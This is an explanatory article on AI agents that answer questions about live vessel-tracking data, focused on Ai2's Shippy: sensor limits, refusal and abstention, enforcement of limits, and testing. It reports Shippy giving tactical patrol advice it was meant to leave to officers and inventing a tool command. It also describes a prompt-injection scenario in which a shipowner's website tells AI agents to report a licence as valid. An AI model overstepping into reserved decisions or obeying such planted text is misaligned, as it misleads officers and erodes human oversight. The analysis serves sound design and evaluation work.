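# Limits, refusals and human decisions in AI agents that answer questions about live monitoring data

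## Monitoring agents, tracking data and reasons not to answer

A monitoring agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that uses tools to query live sensor or tracking data and answers questions about it. The user types an ordinary sentence instead of working through the menus and filters of older systems, and the agent replies with a list, a map link or a short written account. Such agents can be useful to fisheries authorities, which watch very large areas of sea with small teams and few patrol boats. The best documented example is Shippy, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, runs inside Skylight, its free platform for monitoring vessels.

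A wrong answer from an agent that monitors vessels can send a patrol boat miles in the wrong direction, so its designers have to decide which questions it answers and what it does with the rest. Suppose a fisheries officer selects a vessel on the map and types, "Is this vessel fishing illegally in the protected area, and should we send the patrol?" The officer is asking whether the vessel is inside the protected area, whether it is fishing, whether the fishing is an offence, and whether it is worth a patrol. The agent can answer the first question fairly well from tracking data, but that data hardly helps with the last.

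### From question to reply

An agent takes roughly five steps to reply to a question, and each can fail in a different way. Most of the known examples of these failures come from Ai2's *What building Shippy taught us about building agents* (2026).

The model first identifies which vessel, place and period the request refers to, and what kind of answer it calls for. In the officer's sentence, "this vessel" depends on what the officer has selected, "the protected area" may refer to more than one nearby area, and "is fishing" could mean this minute or this week. If the model treats "fishing illegally" as "fishing" without telling the officer, it will return an accurate list of fishing events, which the officer may mistake for a list of offences.

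Next, Shippy converts place names into coordinates and time phrases into dates. When asked about fishing in Panama's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters where a coastal state controls fishing, Shippy is instructed to fetch the boundary from Skylight's database of regions rather than guess it. In a recent round of tests, Ai2 still found that simplified boundary shapes had made Shippy miss events. Dates can also be ambiguous, because "last month" may mean the calendar month or the past thirty days.

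The third step is the call to a tool. In Ai2's early prototypes, the model wrote its own database requests, and some were subtly wrong. Long results come in pages, and badly formed requests silently dropped some of those pages. Other requests looked correct but returned the wrong data because the model had misinterpreted a filter. Ai2 then built a command-line tool that takes a few fixed commands and handles the paging itself. The model later produced a made-up command that the tool does not have.

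The agent then has to read the results. Large results were at first too big for the channel that carried them, so the tool now saves every result to a file. Finally, the agent writes the reply, where the model can add motives or advice that no record contains. Ai2 found Shippy doing this in patrol-planning tasks, where it recommended tactics instead of only supporting a decision. Skylight's *What is Shippy?*, a help page for users, compares the agent to a junior analyst whose data may be right but whose framing and interpretation still need a senior colleague's review.

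Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. An invented command should produce an error message, but a dropped page of results produces a shorter list that looks complete. Skylight links each of Shippy's results to the underlying record so that users can check it. This is a good safeguard against false entries, but it doesn't reveal missing ones. Somebody has to run the query again another way to find those.

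### What the sensors record

Even a correct query can return only what the sensors picked up. Most vessel data starts with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio signal that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Its original purpose was to avoid collisions. According to *Source*, Skylight's AIS help page, a transponder sends its position from the ship's instruments and its identity from details typed in during set-up. A number called the MMSI, supposedly unique to each transponder, links the two. Other ships, shore stations and satellites receive the signal, and Skylight puts the average revisit time of its supplier's network at five to ten minutes.

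Many vessels never send AIS signals. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Most fishing vessels are in none of these classes, so it is rarely illegal for them not to send AIS signals. Many governments also follow their fishing fleets through a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), but Welch, Ames and colleagues (2024) note in *Harnessing AI to map global fishing vessel activity* that VMS data are usually confidential. An agent without access to VMS data may list a boat as untracked even though the boat's own government follows it every day.

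Radar satellites can find vessels that broadcast nothing, even through cloud and darkness, because a hull shows up as a bright spot against the sea. Researchers compare these spots with AIS positions at the moment of the image and count those without a match. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, did this for the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 and found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in publicly accessible AIS data. The result is a range because the team calibrated its classifier for two different assumed mixes of vessels. Of the roughly 30,000 untracked vessels at sea at any given moment, it classified 63 per cent as fishing boats under one assumption and 77 per cent under the other.

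*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) reports that industrial fishing vessels were detected in 47 per cent of coastal marine protected areas (MPAs), waters with special restrictions, between 2022 and 2024. Sixty-seven per cent of the detections had no public track, and the share was 80 per cent in the strictest category of MPA. Welch and colleagues give a much higher figure, roughly 98 per cent, for the world's 4.9 million fishing vessels, but that includes small boats, and fewer than 1 per cent of vessels under 12 metres carry AIS. None of these percentages measures illegal fishing, and a person or agent quoting one has to name the fleet it describes.

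When a vessel stops broadcasting, the cause is often unclear. *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) lists three possible causes: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment or reception, and a crew that switched the device off. Crews can have innocent reasons for switching it off. Skylight mentions some who do so in the Gulf of Guinea because they fear attack.

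Researchers identify the deliberate gaps by elimination. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* discards gaps in waters with very poor satellite reception and gaps that begin or end near the coast, where receivers change over from land to satellite. It then applies rules based on how often the device had been transmitting and how good reception was. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, which covers 2017 to 2019, counted more than 55,000 suspected disabling events more than 50 nautical miles from shore, which hid up to 6 per cent of fishing vessel activity there. These events are only suspected because nobody saw the devices being switched off. The 6 per cent figure also covers different waters from the radar study, so it can't simply be subtracted from that study's figure, but it suggests that switching off accounts for far less of the unseen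 activity than never broadcasting.

Falsified signals are a harder problem because they put wrong answers in the database. Some vessels share an MMSI, by accident or design, which mixes up their tracks. Others change the name or number in the transponder. The Insider's *Морские птицы с диктофонами помогли ученым обнаружить рыболовные суда* cites a Financial Times report that tankers in the Black Sea had falsified AIS data so that the system showed them in two places at once. A researcher at University College London linked at least 12 sanctioned tankers to the practice. An agent that looked up one of those ships would find a correctly formatted but false position.

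Satellite images are much harder to fake but much slower to arrive. Each of the two radar satellites in the study by Paolo and colleagues repeated its track every 12 days, so together they passed over a typical coastal location about every six days. One of them stopped working in December 2021. Optical satellites add detail, but *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*, from Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that publishes vessel-tracking data, notes that they need daylight and clear skies. A radar image from Tuesday is good evidence of where the vessel was that day, but only background for the officer who wants to know on Friday where it is now.

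No sensor in this list records fishing directly. Analysts infer it from movement, since a vessel hauling a net changes speed and direction in ways that one in transit does not. The inference is stronger for trawlers than for boats that set pots or gillnets, according to *Habitat selection differs between social and solitary foraging in a wide-ranging seabird*, which used such estimates. Untracked vessels have no movement record, so Paolo and colleagues classified them as fishing or non-fishing vessels from their length and their surroundings, such as depth and distance from port. The classification was about 90 per cent accurate on test data, but it does not show whether a fishing vessel was fishing at the time.

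Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, address the objection that a vessel in their satellite images might only be passing through. They compared detections in each MPA with the fishing hours estimated there from AIS and found a close correlation. This is a reasonable basis for estimating fishing across an MPA, but not for answering the officer's question about one boat. They also point out that most MPAs worldwide allow fishing, so a vessel can be fishing inside one lawfully.

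### No vessel there and no vessel seen

Suppose the officer instead asks whether any vessels were in the protected area last night, and the agent's query returns an empty list. The list may be empty because no vessels were there, because no sensor recorded a vessel that was there, or because the query missed an existing record.

How much an empty list should change anyone's mind depends on the chance that the sensors would have recorded a vessel had one been there. Call that chance d, and let p be the probability of a vessel's presence before anyone looked. If false detections are rare enough to ignore, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a vessel was there although nothing appeared:

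p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Paolo and colleagues estimate that radar detects around 80 per cent of vessels between 25 and 50 metres long. If the satellite passed over while a vessel of that size would have been there, the chance of detecting it, d, is 0.8. With even odds that the vessel was present, an empty image cuts the probability of presence from 50 to about 17 per cent. If the satellite passes every six days and the vessel would have stayed for only two, at some point between passes, the chance of a pass during its stay is one in three. d then falls to about 0.27, and an empty result lowers the probability only to 42 per cent. With no pass at all, d is zero and the probability stays at 50 per cent. AIS cannot detect a boat without a transponder, so its d for such a boat is always zero, however good the reception.

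An empty query result is therefore evidence of absence only if the sensors covered the place and time and could have detected that kind of vessel. The radar study left out most of the open ocean and everything within a kilometre of shore, missed most vessels under 15 metres, and detected fewer vessels when they were close together. The study could not measure its false alarms directly because "there is no ground-truth data on where vessels are not present".

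The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* reports that a quarter of 1,380 strictly protected areas "had no fishing vessels present" from 2017 to 2021. This wording is loose, because the satellites established only that no fishing vessel appeared in the images. After five years of repeated passes, that is fairly good evidence that large vessels were absent but poor evidence about small ones. An agent answering from one night of data has much less support for saying that no vessels were present. It should write "no vessel detected" and give the sensor, the time of the last pass and the sizes of vessel the sensor could have detected.

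### Four reasons not to answer

The simplest reason for an agent to decline a question is that it is off topic. Developers set a scope restriction, which limits the questions an agent answers and the data and actions it can reach, and the agent refuses requests outside it. Where they set the limit is partly a matter of preference. Skylight told users that its earlier chat tool did not handle questions such as what Indonesia's maritime laws are, but when it launched Shippy, it announced that the agent could draw on a database of marine regulations.

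A question can be on topic and still have no answer in the data. The earlier tool also did not handle "Is this vessel involved in smuggling?", which was classed as speculation. An agent abstains when it declines a permitted question because the evidence or its own competence is insufficient. Abstention differs from refusal in what would change the outcome. Another satellite pass might show where a vessel was, but more passes would not bring a request for a recipe within a maritime agent's scope.

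Sometimes an answer exists but the user isn't allowed to see it. Skylight's customers keep private watchlists and areas of interest, and Shippy does not answer questions about what another user is doing on the platform. If an agent searches only the records open to one account and finds nothing, it can correctly report that the user can see no matching records, but a report that none exist may be false.

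The fourth reason not to answer is that the decision belongs to a person. A reserved decision is a judgement that only an accountable person may make, such as whether a vessel broke the law or where a patrol goes. Ai2 bars Shippy from making legal determinations. Similarly, Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) introduces 11 risk indicators computed from AIS data, including suspected AIS disabling and long voyages, and states that they are neither evidence of wrongdoing nor legal determinations. Better data would make the officer's judgement easier but would not transfer it to the agent.

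### The patrol question, divided

The officer's sentence runs into the second and fourth of these reasons and also contains a part that the agent can simply answer. An agent that declined the whole of it would be guilty of over-refusal, declining a question that it should have answered, because the vessel's position is exactly what the officer needs. A sound reply might read like this, with invented details:

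> The vessel broadcast positions inside the protected area from 02:10 to 06:40 today; the latest is 20 minutes old. A model classified its speed and turns as resembling longline fishing, but no image shows its gear. The position data has a gap from 03:30 to 04:15, and the cause is unknown. The regulations on file prohibit longlining here. I have no permit records. The duty officer decides whether this is an offence and whether to send the patrol.

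The agent can report the positions, times and listed regulation, with links to the records. It must qualify the fishing label and the gap, since each has more than one explanation. It must not say whether the vessel committed an offence, because the vessel may hold an exemption, the regulation on file may be out of date, and a court may require proof that a track cannot provide.

Deciding whether to send a patrol is separate from deciding whether a ship has committed an offence, and an officer may reasonably send a boat to find out before there is proof. FIU's *Now you see them*, a news release from Florida International University, describes more than 3,600 journeys off West Africa during which fishing vessels appeared to have switched off AIS, and attributes 73 per cent of them to 11 ships. The release says that a gap in AIS does not prove illegal fishing, but Stephen Pires, one of the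 researchers, still advises authorities to board those ships, ask questions and request documents. The decision to send a boat also depends on fuel, weather, the crew's safety and what else the boat could be doing that day, little of which is in the tracking data.

The agent can still help with the decision. It can work out how long the patrol boat would need to reach the vessel's last position, which is arithmetic on recorded facts. Ai2 counted tactical recommendations like "leave at four and approach from the south" as overstepping. Some answers fall in between, such as a list of vessels ranked by risk, which doesn't explicitly recommend anything but may still determine where the boat goes.

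## What developers' documents show about deployed agents

A developer who wants an agent to leave patrol decisions to people must choose where in the software to put that rule. Ai2's account of how it built Shippy, published on 13 July 2026, describes in unusual detail where it put each rule. Ai2 built some rules into the programs around the model, where the model cannot break them, and wrote others only as instructions for the model to read.

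### The parts of Shippy

Ai2 divides Shippy into a "soul", skills and a configuration. The soul is the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before any user speaks to it. It sets the agent's persona and the limits on its behaviour. The skills are plain text files that explain how to do particular jobs, such as querying events, looking up the boundaries of an EEZ or MPA, interpreting a vessel's track and making a map link. Ai2 packages the soul and skills together as one version, so a tester who finds a bad answer can tell which instructions the model was using.

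The configuration specifies the language model, currently Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the harness, the program that passes messages between the user, the model and the tools. Shippy's harness is OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Ai2 can replace the model or the harness without rebuilding the package. But models differ in how closely they follow a prompt, so the same instructions may produce different behaviour with a new model. Ai2 reruns its tests whenever it changes the model.

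The model gets vessel data through ordinary software. Skylight's programming interface (API), through which other programs request its data, offers two read-only operations, search and aggregate, on events, vessels, regions, satellite images and tracks. The command-line tool uses the API and provides short commands for the usual requests. Ai2 describes no command that would let Shippy alter a vessel's record or dispatch a boat. Nobody can persuade an agent to use a command it doesn't have, and although the model may invent one, as Ai2 found, the tool won't run it.

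### The Panama query, step by step

Ai2's worked example is the request "show me fishing activity in Panama's EEZ last month". When the user opens the conversation, Ai2's hosting system, Mothership, starts a separate copy of Shippy for that session and gives it the user's access token. The token is a signed credential that identifies the account to Skylight's servers, which return only data that the account may see. A fisheries officer in the Philippines therefore gets only that account's watchlists, whatever the model does. This does not protect data if the account has wider access than it should, or if someone else is using the token.

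The model then reads the skill for querying events and, if it follows the instructions, fetches Panama's boundary from the regions database. A skill is only text, so the model can skip a step, and it has to improvise when a question fits no skill. Panama has waters on two oceans, and an officer stationed on the Pacific coast may want only the Pacific waters. Skylight's *How Shippy Is Evaluated*, a public list of standards for the agent, requires Shippy to clarify ambiguous boundaries with the user first.

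Next, Shippy runs the command "skylight events search", with options that filter the results. The tool logs in, fetches every page of results and returns a detailed error message if the command is malformed. It does not check whether a well-formed command matches what the officer asked for. If the model picked the wrong meaning of "last month", the officer gets a complete and accurate list for the wrong period. To address this, Skylight has Shippy state the exact dates and time zone it used, but the officer still has to notice the mismatch.

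The tool saves the results to a file, and the model can write and run its own code to analyze them. Ai2 also lets the model install software and bring in other datasets for longer analyses. Letting the model write its own code removes some of the protection that the command-line tool provided, because that code can silently drop results, as the prototypes' improvised database requests did. Ai2 does not say whether anything except the skill's instructions stops the model from writing code that calls the API directly. If the model did this, the token would still limit it to one account's data.

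Finally, Shippy writes the list, credits partners such as Global Fishing Watch for details about the vessels, and adds links that open the results on Skylight's map. The events come from Skylight's classification models, which label behaviour such as fishing. A user who follows a link can check whether Shippy copied the record correctly, but if the classifier mistook a vessel in transit for one fishing, the map will show the same wrong label.

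### Instructions and hard limits

Five of Shippy's stated limits matter most for enforcement work. Ai2 says explicitly that the system prompt bans legal determinations and speculation. It is less explicit about where the limits on defence requests and raw AIS positions are set, so the table gives the most likely reading of its account.

| Limit | What enforces it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
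| No legal determinations | System prompt | The model calls the fishing "illegal" in passing |
| No speculation about intent | System prompt | The model suggests a motive for a gap in the track |
| No defence-related requests | Probably instructions | A military user phrases the request as a fisheries question |
| No raw AIS positions | Probably instructions | The model prints coordinates that it read while interpreting a track |
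| No data of other users | Access token and separate session | The server or the account has the wrong permissions |

Only the limit on other users' data holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, because Ai2 gave each user session its own deployment. OpenClaw's security documentation warns that anyone who can message a shared agent can steer everything the agent has permission to do. It therefore recommends one installation per user, or at most one per group of people who trust one another. Skylight serves agencies in more than 70 countries, which can hardly count as one such group, so Ai2 could not rely on instructions for this limit.

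Questions that other users cannot see may still be visible to the provider. Skylight explains on its help page that its team can see users' questions, partly to trace errors, and that Anthropic may keep them for up to 30 days. An agency that asks about fishing hotspots before a patrol is telling both organisations roughly where it may be going.

Some of the other limits would be hard to build into the software. Access rights can't allow "the vessel was inside the area at 03:00" and block "the vessel was breaking the law at 03:00", because the model can write either sentence from the same record. Ai2 could add a program that scans replies for words like "illegal", but it would also block quotations from the regulations, and it would miss "the captain had no business being there". The defence limit has a similar problem. Skylight built Shippy for coast guards, among other agencies, and a search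 for untracked vessels around an island looks the same whether the user is looking for poachers or a foreign navy.

The limit on raw positions is different because a server could withhold them. But Shippy needs positions to interpret a track, so Ai2 would first have to move that interpretation out of the model. Skylight doesn't explain the rule, but it may exist because commercial suppliers of AIS data usually restrict redistribution.

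Ai2 could also have trained the limits into the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, such as exchanges in which the agent declines to give a legal verdict. It put them in the prompt because people can audit and revise them there. If a fisheries lawyer objects to a sentence in the prompt, Ai2 can rewrite it and rerun the tests. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and nobody can find a rule by reading those numbers. A prompt also carries over when Ai2 changes models, whereas fine-tuning would have to start again. These are good reasons, but so far Ai2 gets most of the benefit, because its account paraphrases the prompt without printing it.

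A prompt cannot block an answer. The model receives it as text, along with the user's question and the tools' output, and produces the reply that its training makes likely from that combined input. OpenClaw calls guardrails in a system prompt "soft guidance only" and uses tool restrictions, command approval, isolation and lists of permitted users for hard enforcement. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* covers the file that probably gave Ai2 the word "soul". It recommends using the file for things such as tone, humour and boundaries, and warns developers against making it "a security policy dump".

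OpenClaw's hard controls suit an agent whose worst mistake is an action, such as deleting files or sending a message to the wrong person. Shippy's worst mistake is more likely to be a false statement that an officer believes. Restrictions on tools don't catch false statements, so Ai2 has to depend on the prompt, testing and the officer.

### Fifteen standards and a pass mark

Skylight's list has 15 standards. Four concern the quality of answers: whether the data match what a user would get by filtering the map, whether rephrasing a question changes the answer, whether Shippy states its dates and time zone, and whether it uses official boundaries. Three concern communication: tone, explaining a complex query before running it, and crediting sources. Five cover staying on maritime topics, stating facts without making legal judgements or guessing at intent, declining defence requests, summarising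 AIS data instead of exposing raw positions, and protecting other users' information. The other three cover patrol planning, map links and help with Skylight's documentation.

The data accuracy standard compares Shippy's answers with Skylight's own map, so it tests whether the agent reports Skylight's data faithfully, not whether those data match what happened at sea.

The list has no standard for abstention. Skylight promises in its launch announcement, *Meet Shippy*, that Shippy "stops rather than guessing" when a question goes beyond its scope, but no published standard measures whether it admits that the data are insufficient or qualifies an empty result. The closest is the ban on speculating about intent, which is much narrower. The list also has no standard for over-refusal. An agent that declined too many questions about protected areas would do well on all five standards that limit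 it, and only the standards for accuracy and patrol planning would be likely to expose the problem. Skylight invites users to propose further criteria, and abstention and over-refusal would be sensible additions.

To turn the standards into tests, Ai2 has subject experts write scenarios, choose the criteria for each and set their weights. In a query about fishing events, accurate data count most, then the boundary and time frame, then attribution and style. Ai2 runs each scenario in a real Shippy session against live data, using an open evaluation framework called Harbor. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers against written criteria, gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1 and explains the score in writing. If the weights w add up to 1 and the scores are s, the total is

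S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the reply passes if S reaches a fixed threshold T.

A weighted total lets good marks on one criterion make up for bad marks on another. A reply that fails one criterion completely but is otherwise perfect scores 1 minus that criterion's weight, so it falls below the pass threshold, T, only if the weight is greater than 1 − T. Ai2 publishes neither its weights nor its threshold. If T were 0.8, a reply with perfect data that also declared the captain guilty would pass if the ban on legal determinations had a weight of 0.15, and fail if it had a weight of 0.25. The experts can avoid this by weighting the ban heavily in scenarios meant to test it. It would be safer to fail every reply that breaks such a limit, whatever its total.

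Testing on live data is realistic because a database change that breaks the agent will show up in the scores. But the scores are harder to interpret, because the correct answer to a question such as how many fishing events occurred in an EEZ last week changes weekly. Testers need a new answer key for each run, and a lower score may come from the new data rather than the new version of the agent. Ai2 does not explain how it separates these causes. Its experts also mark individual responses as correct or incorrect to check the judge's marks, but Ai2 has not published how often the experts and the judge agree.

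The model's randomness also makes testing difficult. Suppose Shippy gives improper advice in one out of twenty replies to the same request. A test that runs the request once will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 59 runs. Ai2 does not say how many scenarios it uses or how many times it runs each one.

Ai2 reruns the suite whenever the skills, the model or the underlying data change, and it holds back any version that does worse on its criteria. This is a good rule for preventing new faults, but it still allows Ai2 to release a version with a known weakness, as long as that version is no worse than the one before.

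### What went wrong in the latest run

According to Ai2, Shippy scored consistently on data retrieval and on its guardrails, refusing requests for military intelligence, keeping users' data separate and crediting its sources correctly. Ai2 gave no figures and, as of early October 2026, does not appear to have published any. It disclosed three problems, which differ greatly in how easily it can fix them: the tactical recommendations in patrol planning, the events missed because of simplified boundaries, and the invented command.

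The invented command did the least damage because the tool's error messages help the model recover. The user probably loses a few seconds. It would be worse if the model stopped trying the command and answered without the data, but Ai2 does not report this happening.

The missed events are harder to notice but easier to fix. Software stores a maritime boundary as a long series of points, and dropping some of them makes a search faster but can cut off parts of the area. The protected area of Cordillera de Coiba off Panama covers 26,200 square miles, or about 68,000 square kilometres, according to Grist's *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters*. If the area were square and the simplified boundary ran one kilometre inside the true one on every side, a search would leave out roughly 1,000 square kilometres, or 1.5 per cent of the area. The share of missed events could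 be much higher, because some crews deliberately fish along the edge of a reserve, where a kilometre can determine whether there was an offence. Ai2 can fix this by searching with the full boundary, after which the error should not recur.

The tactical recommendations are the most worrying of the three because Ai2 has no such fix for them. It plans to improve the skills, which means rewording instructions and testing again. Ai2 reports that the agent overstepped in ordinary patrol-planning tasks, without anyone tricking it. In these tasks, a helpful answer and an improper one can differ by a single sentence.

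### Where the documents conflict

In its launch announcement, Skylight makes the problem harder by suggesting that users ask, "Any fishing hotspots in this area worth considering for my patrol path?", while leaving decisions about patrols to "the humans in the room". Shippy could answer the question and leave the decision to the user by listing clusters of recent events with their dates and the gaps in satellite coverage. But asking what is "worth considering" is a request for an opinion, and the easiest reply is a recommendation, which Ai2's tests would count as overstepping. The published standard for patrol planning requires Shippy to gather vessel activity, legal context and logistics, but doesn't define where gathering ends. A clearer rule might let Shippy sort places by a measure the user has chosen, such as the number of events this week, but not tell the user where to go or when.

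Sources on Skylight also differ over the word "suspicious". Skylight's help page describes Shippy as designed to avoid "characterizing vessel activity as inherently suspicious", while Grist reports that Shippy "can identify potentially suspicious behavior" and flag it for human review. Both may be roughly right. Skylight looks for events such as ships meeting at sea or disappearing from tracking because they sometimes accompany illegal fishing, so even a neutrally worded list of these events implies some suspicion. Leaving out the adjective makes the reply fairer to the crew, but choosing which events to list still involves judgement.

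A more practical conflict concerns the open web. The launch announcement emphasises that analysts can trace each result back to a Skylight record, but Skylight's help page ranks the agent's sources as Skylight's data, then approved outside datasets, then public information from the web. A web page may be out of date or wrong, and it may contain an accusation. If a newspaper has called a ship a poacher, Shippy can repeat the claim with an accurate link and make no legal determination of its own, but the officer still reads that the ship is a poacher.

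Web pages can also carry hidden instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts text on a page that causes a model reading it to ignore its developer's instructions. A shipowner could in principle add a line to a company website telling any AI agent to report that the ship's licence is valid. OpenClaw advises developers to turn off web search and browsing for agents with tools unless the agents need them, or to have a separate model without tools read the page and pass on a summary. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* repeats that untrusted content is a threat even if only one trusted person can message the agent.

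Ai2 restricts each session's network access to the services it needs, which should make it harder for an attacker to get data out. This restriction doesn't prevent a false statement on a permitted page from reaching the answer. Ai2 doesn't explain how Shippy reads the web, and it lists no skill for web searches.

Skylight's help page claims more about Shippy's ability to abstain than Ai2's technical account supports. It says Shippy was "Trained to be honest about limits", but Ai2 put those limits in the prompt, not in the training. Skylight may mean the general training that Anthropic gave Claude, or may be using "trained" loosely. The page also describes Shippy as aware of its own limitations, but later warns that it can hallucinate, or produce false statements that look like facts. The warning is safer to rely on, because a model that always recognised the limits of its knowledge should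 not hallucinate.

Finally, it isn't clear who will check Shippy's interpretations. The product page, also titled *Meet Shippy*, advertises that users need no training in mapping software, and the launch announcement recommends the agent to countries whose watch floors are short of staff. Yet Skylight's help page requires a strong understanding of Skylight's data and asks for senior-level review of Shippy's interpretations. An office with one junior officer on the night shift would struggle to provide that review, even though it has the most use for the agent.

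### Global Nature Watch and Windward

Other developers have divided the work differently. *Global Nature Watch Turns Data into Environmental Intelligence* describes an agent that answers questions about forests, grasslands and other land. Development Seed, an engineering company, built it with Land & Carbon Lab, an initiative of the World Resources Institute and the Bezos Earth Fund. The agent draws on more than 80 peer-reviewed datasets. It uses AI mainly to choose data and run analyses, and as little as possible to write free text. The platform was renamed Global Nature Watch Horizon in July 2026, and Global Forest Watch (2026) still described it as in preview.

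Development Seed's *Global Nature Watch* has an architecture similar to Shippy's. A language model turns the question into a series of steps, and conventional mapping tools carry them out. Testing should be easier than for Shippy, because a figure for grassland loss in a past year does not change, while a week's fishing events do. Development Seed compares outputs with expected results. The system is open source, so outsiders can inspect the code.

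Development Seed goes too far, though, when it writes that tying answers to peer-reviewed data means "avoiding hallucinations". One of its example queries is how much grassland Argentina lost "during the last global beef price boom". Grassland maps don't contain the dates of beef price booms, so the model has to get them from somewhere else, and a wrong guess would produce an accurate chart of the wrong years. The model could also get the dates wrong for "last month" in the Panama query. Development Seed also recommends the platform to governments as a guide for enforcement, but neither of its descriptions lists decisions that the agent must leave to people.

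Windward, a maritime intelligence company, relies more on contractual terms. Its usage guide, *AI Systems and Tools*, does not name its AI agent, MAI Expert, but covers the company's "generative AI subject matter experts" and automated workflows as a group. These tools summarise a vessel's risk, screen the news for negative reports and draft emails to business partners. The guide requires users to cross-check all the information before relying on it and to treat the output as general reference, not fact. The tools are not meant to provide legal, financial or safety advice, and Windward accepts no liability for the accuracy, usefulness or lawfulness of what they produce.

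Terms like these establish who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't make one less likely. They also put a heavy burden on users, since anyone who cross-checked everything would save little time. Ai2 gives users similar advice, but it also built tools and tests that catch some errors before a user sees them. Windward may have done the same, but a usage guide would be an unlikely place to describe it.

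Windward warns that its non-English output may misinterpret specialised maritime terms, and it treats the English version as authoritative. Skylight tells users that Shippy works in all languages but gives no such warning, and none of its 15 standards mentions language. Skylight's users work in about 70 countries, and a mistranslated term for a type of fishing gear could change whether a vessel appears to be breaking the rules.

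### Planned changes

Ai2 plans several additions that will affect how well the current limits work, including sending simple lookups to smaller, faster models. OpenClaw warns that smaller models are generally easier to manipulate and more likely to misuse tools, so instructions that work on Claude Opus 4.6 may work less well on a smaller model. It's also hard to tell in advance which questions are simple. "Is this boat allowed here?" looks like a quick lookup but requires a legal determination.

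Another plan is to give Shippy a memory that lasts between conversations. Shippy would remember an analyst's jurisdiction, so the analyst could ask for "fishing activity this week" without naming an EEZ. This would save time, but if the analyst moved to another post or covered for a colleague, the same request could return results for the wrong waters. Analysts could spot the mistake if Shippy had to name the area in every answer, as it already must with dates. Ai2 also wants Shippy to move the map and apply filters itself. That would be convenient, but a user who checked an answer on that map would be relying on the agent's choice of what to show.

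On 23 September 2026, Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2 that will extend this kind of agent beyond Skylight. Skylight's *Ai2 and Global Fishing Watch unite to bring AI agents* sets out the partners' plans to develop more agents like Shippy. Under these plans, users will be able to ask about a vessel's history or unusual patterns around an MPA, and the agent will return vessels, events and "insights" for further investigation. People will decide what the signals mean and how to act on them.

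The two organisations will also share more of their data. Skylight's real-time vessel detections will appear in Global Fishing Watch's portal for managers of marine areas, and the partners aim for "a unified detection pipeline". This should help users find vessels sooner, but it will make detections harder to check independently. An analyst who doubts a Skylight detection can currently look for the vessel in Global Fishing Watch's data, which is produced separately, so a match is some evidence that the detection is correct. Once both sites use the same pipeline, its errors will appear on both.

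In the same announcement, Namrata Kolla, who heads Skylight, said that its partners want to own their data and "leverage open models". Shippy currently depends on a closed model from Anthropic. With an open model running on Skylight's own machines, agencies could avoid sending their questions to a third company. Under Ai2's design, switching models would be a configuration change, but every limit that exists only in the prompt would need retesting.

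### How far to trust a developer's account

Developers' admissions of failure deserve more weight than their assurances. Ai2 gained little by revealing that Shippy invents commands and gives tactical advice, so those failures almost certainly happened. There may well be others, since Ai2 described these only as the clearest patterns in its latest run. Its description of the software is also fairly credible, because much of it is specific enough for another engineer to criticise. Ai2's statement that Shippy refuses military requests correctly is much weaker evidence. Ai2 built the agent, oversaw the scenarios and set the pass mark. It also gave no count of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the refusal rate was 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent.

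Press coverage does not independently confirm the limits that developers state. GeekWire's *Ai2's Skylight project launches Shippy* lists the agent's limits and attributes them to Skylight, without describing any test of its own. A limit that appears in a help page, an announcement and a news story is therefore still a single claim by the developer.

Shippy's early users are best placed to check the claims. They include the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime and the Joint Analytical Cell, a coalition that analyses data for fisheries enforcement. The Cell is not entirely independent, because Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 both work within it. An analyst could still run a useful test without the developer's help. They could put Skylight's own question about patrol hotspots to Shippy sixty times in fresh sessions, then again in Spanish and French, and count the replies that include advice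 on where to send a patrol boat.

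## Theory: when declining is better than answering

Skylight's 15 standards include no rule for when Shippy should decline a permitted question because the evidence is weak. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, has a simple rule based on the probability that the answer is right and the harm that a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Both are hard to estimate for a question about a fishing vessel, but a developer who ignores them still makes an assumption about each.

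### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

points. This is above 0, the score for declining, only if

p > c/(1 + c)

If c is 1, a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so the agent should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If c is 9, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.9.

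The rule predates language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an analysis of recognition machines that can reject an input instead of guessing what it is. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits Chow with showing that a cost threshold of this kind is optimal. Later work on this "reject option" added two measures. The answer rate, called coverage in the technical literature, is the share of questions that an agent answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers. A developer should report both, because an agent that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest has a selective risk of zero.

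The rule also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that the agent's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The statistician A. P. Dawid defined calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain.

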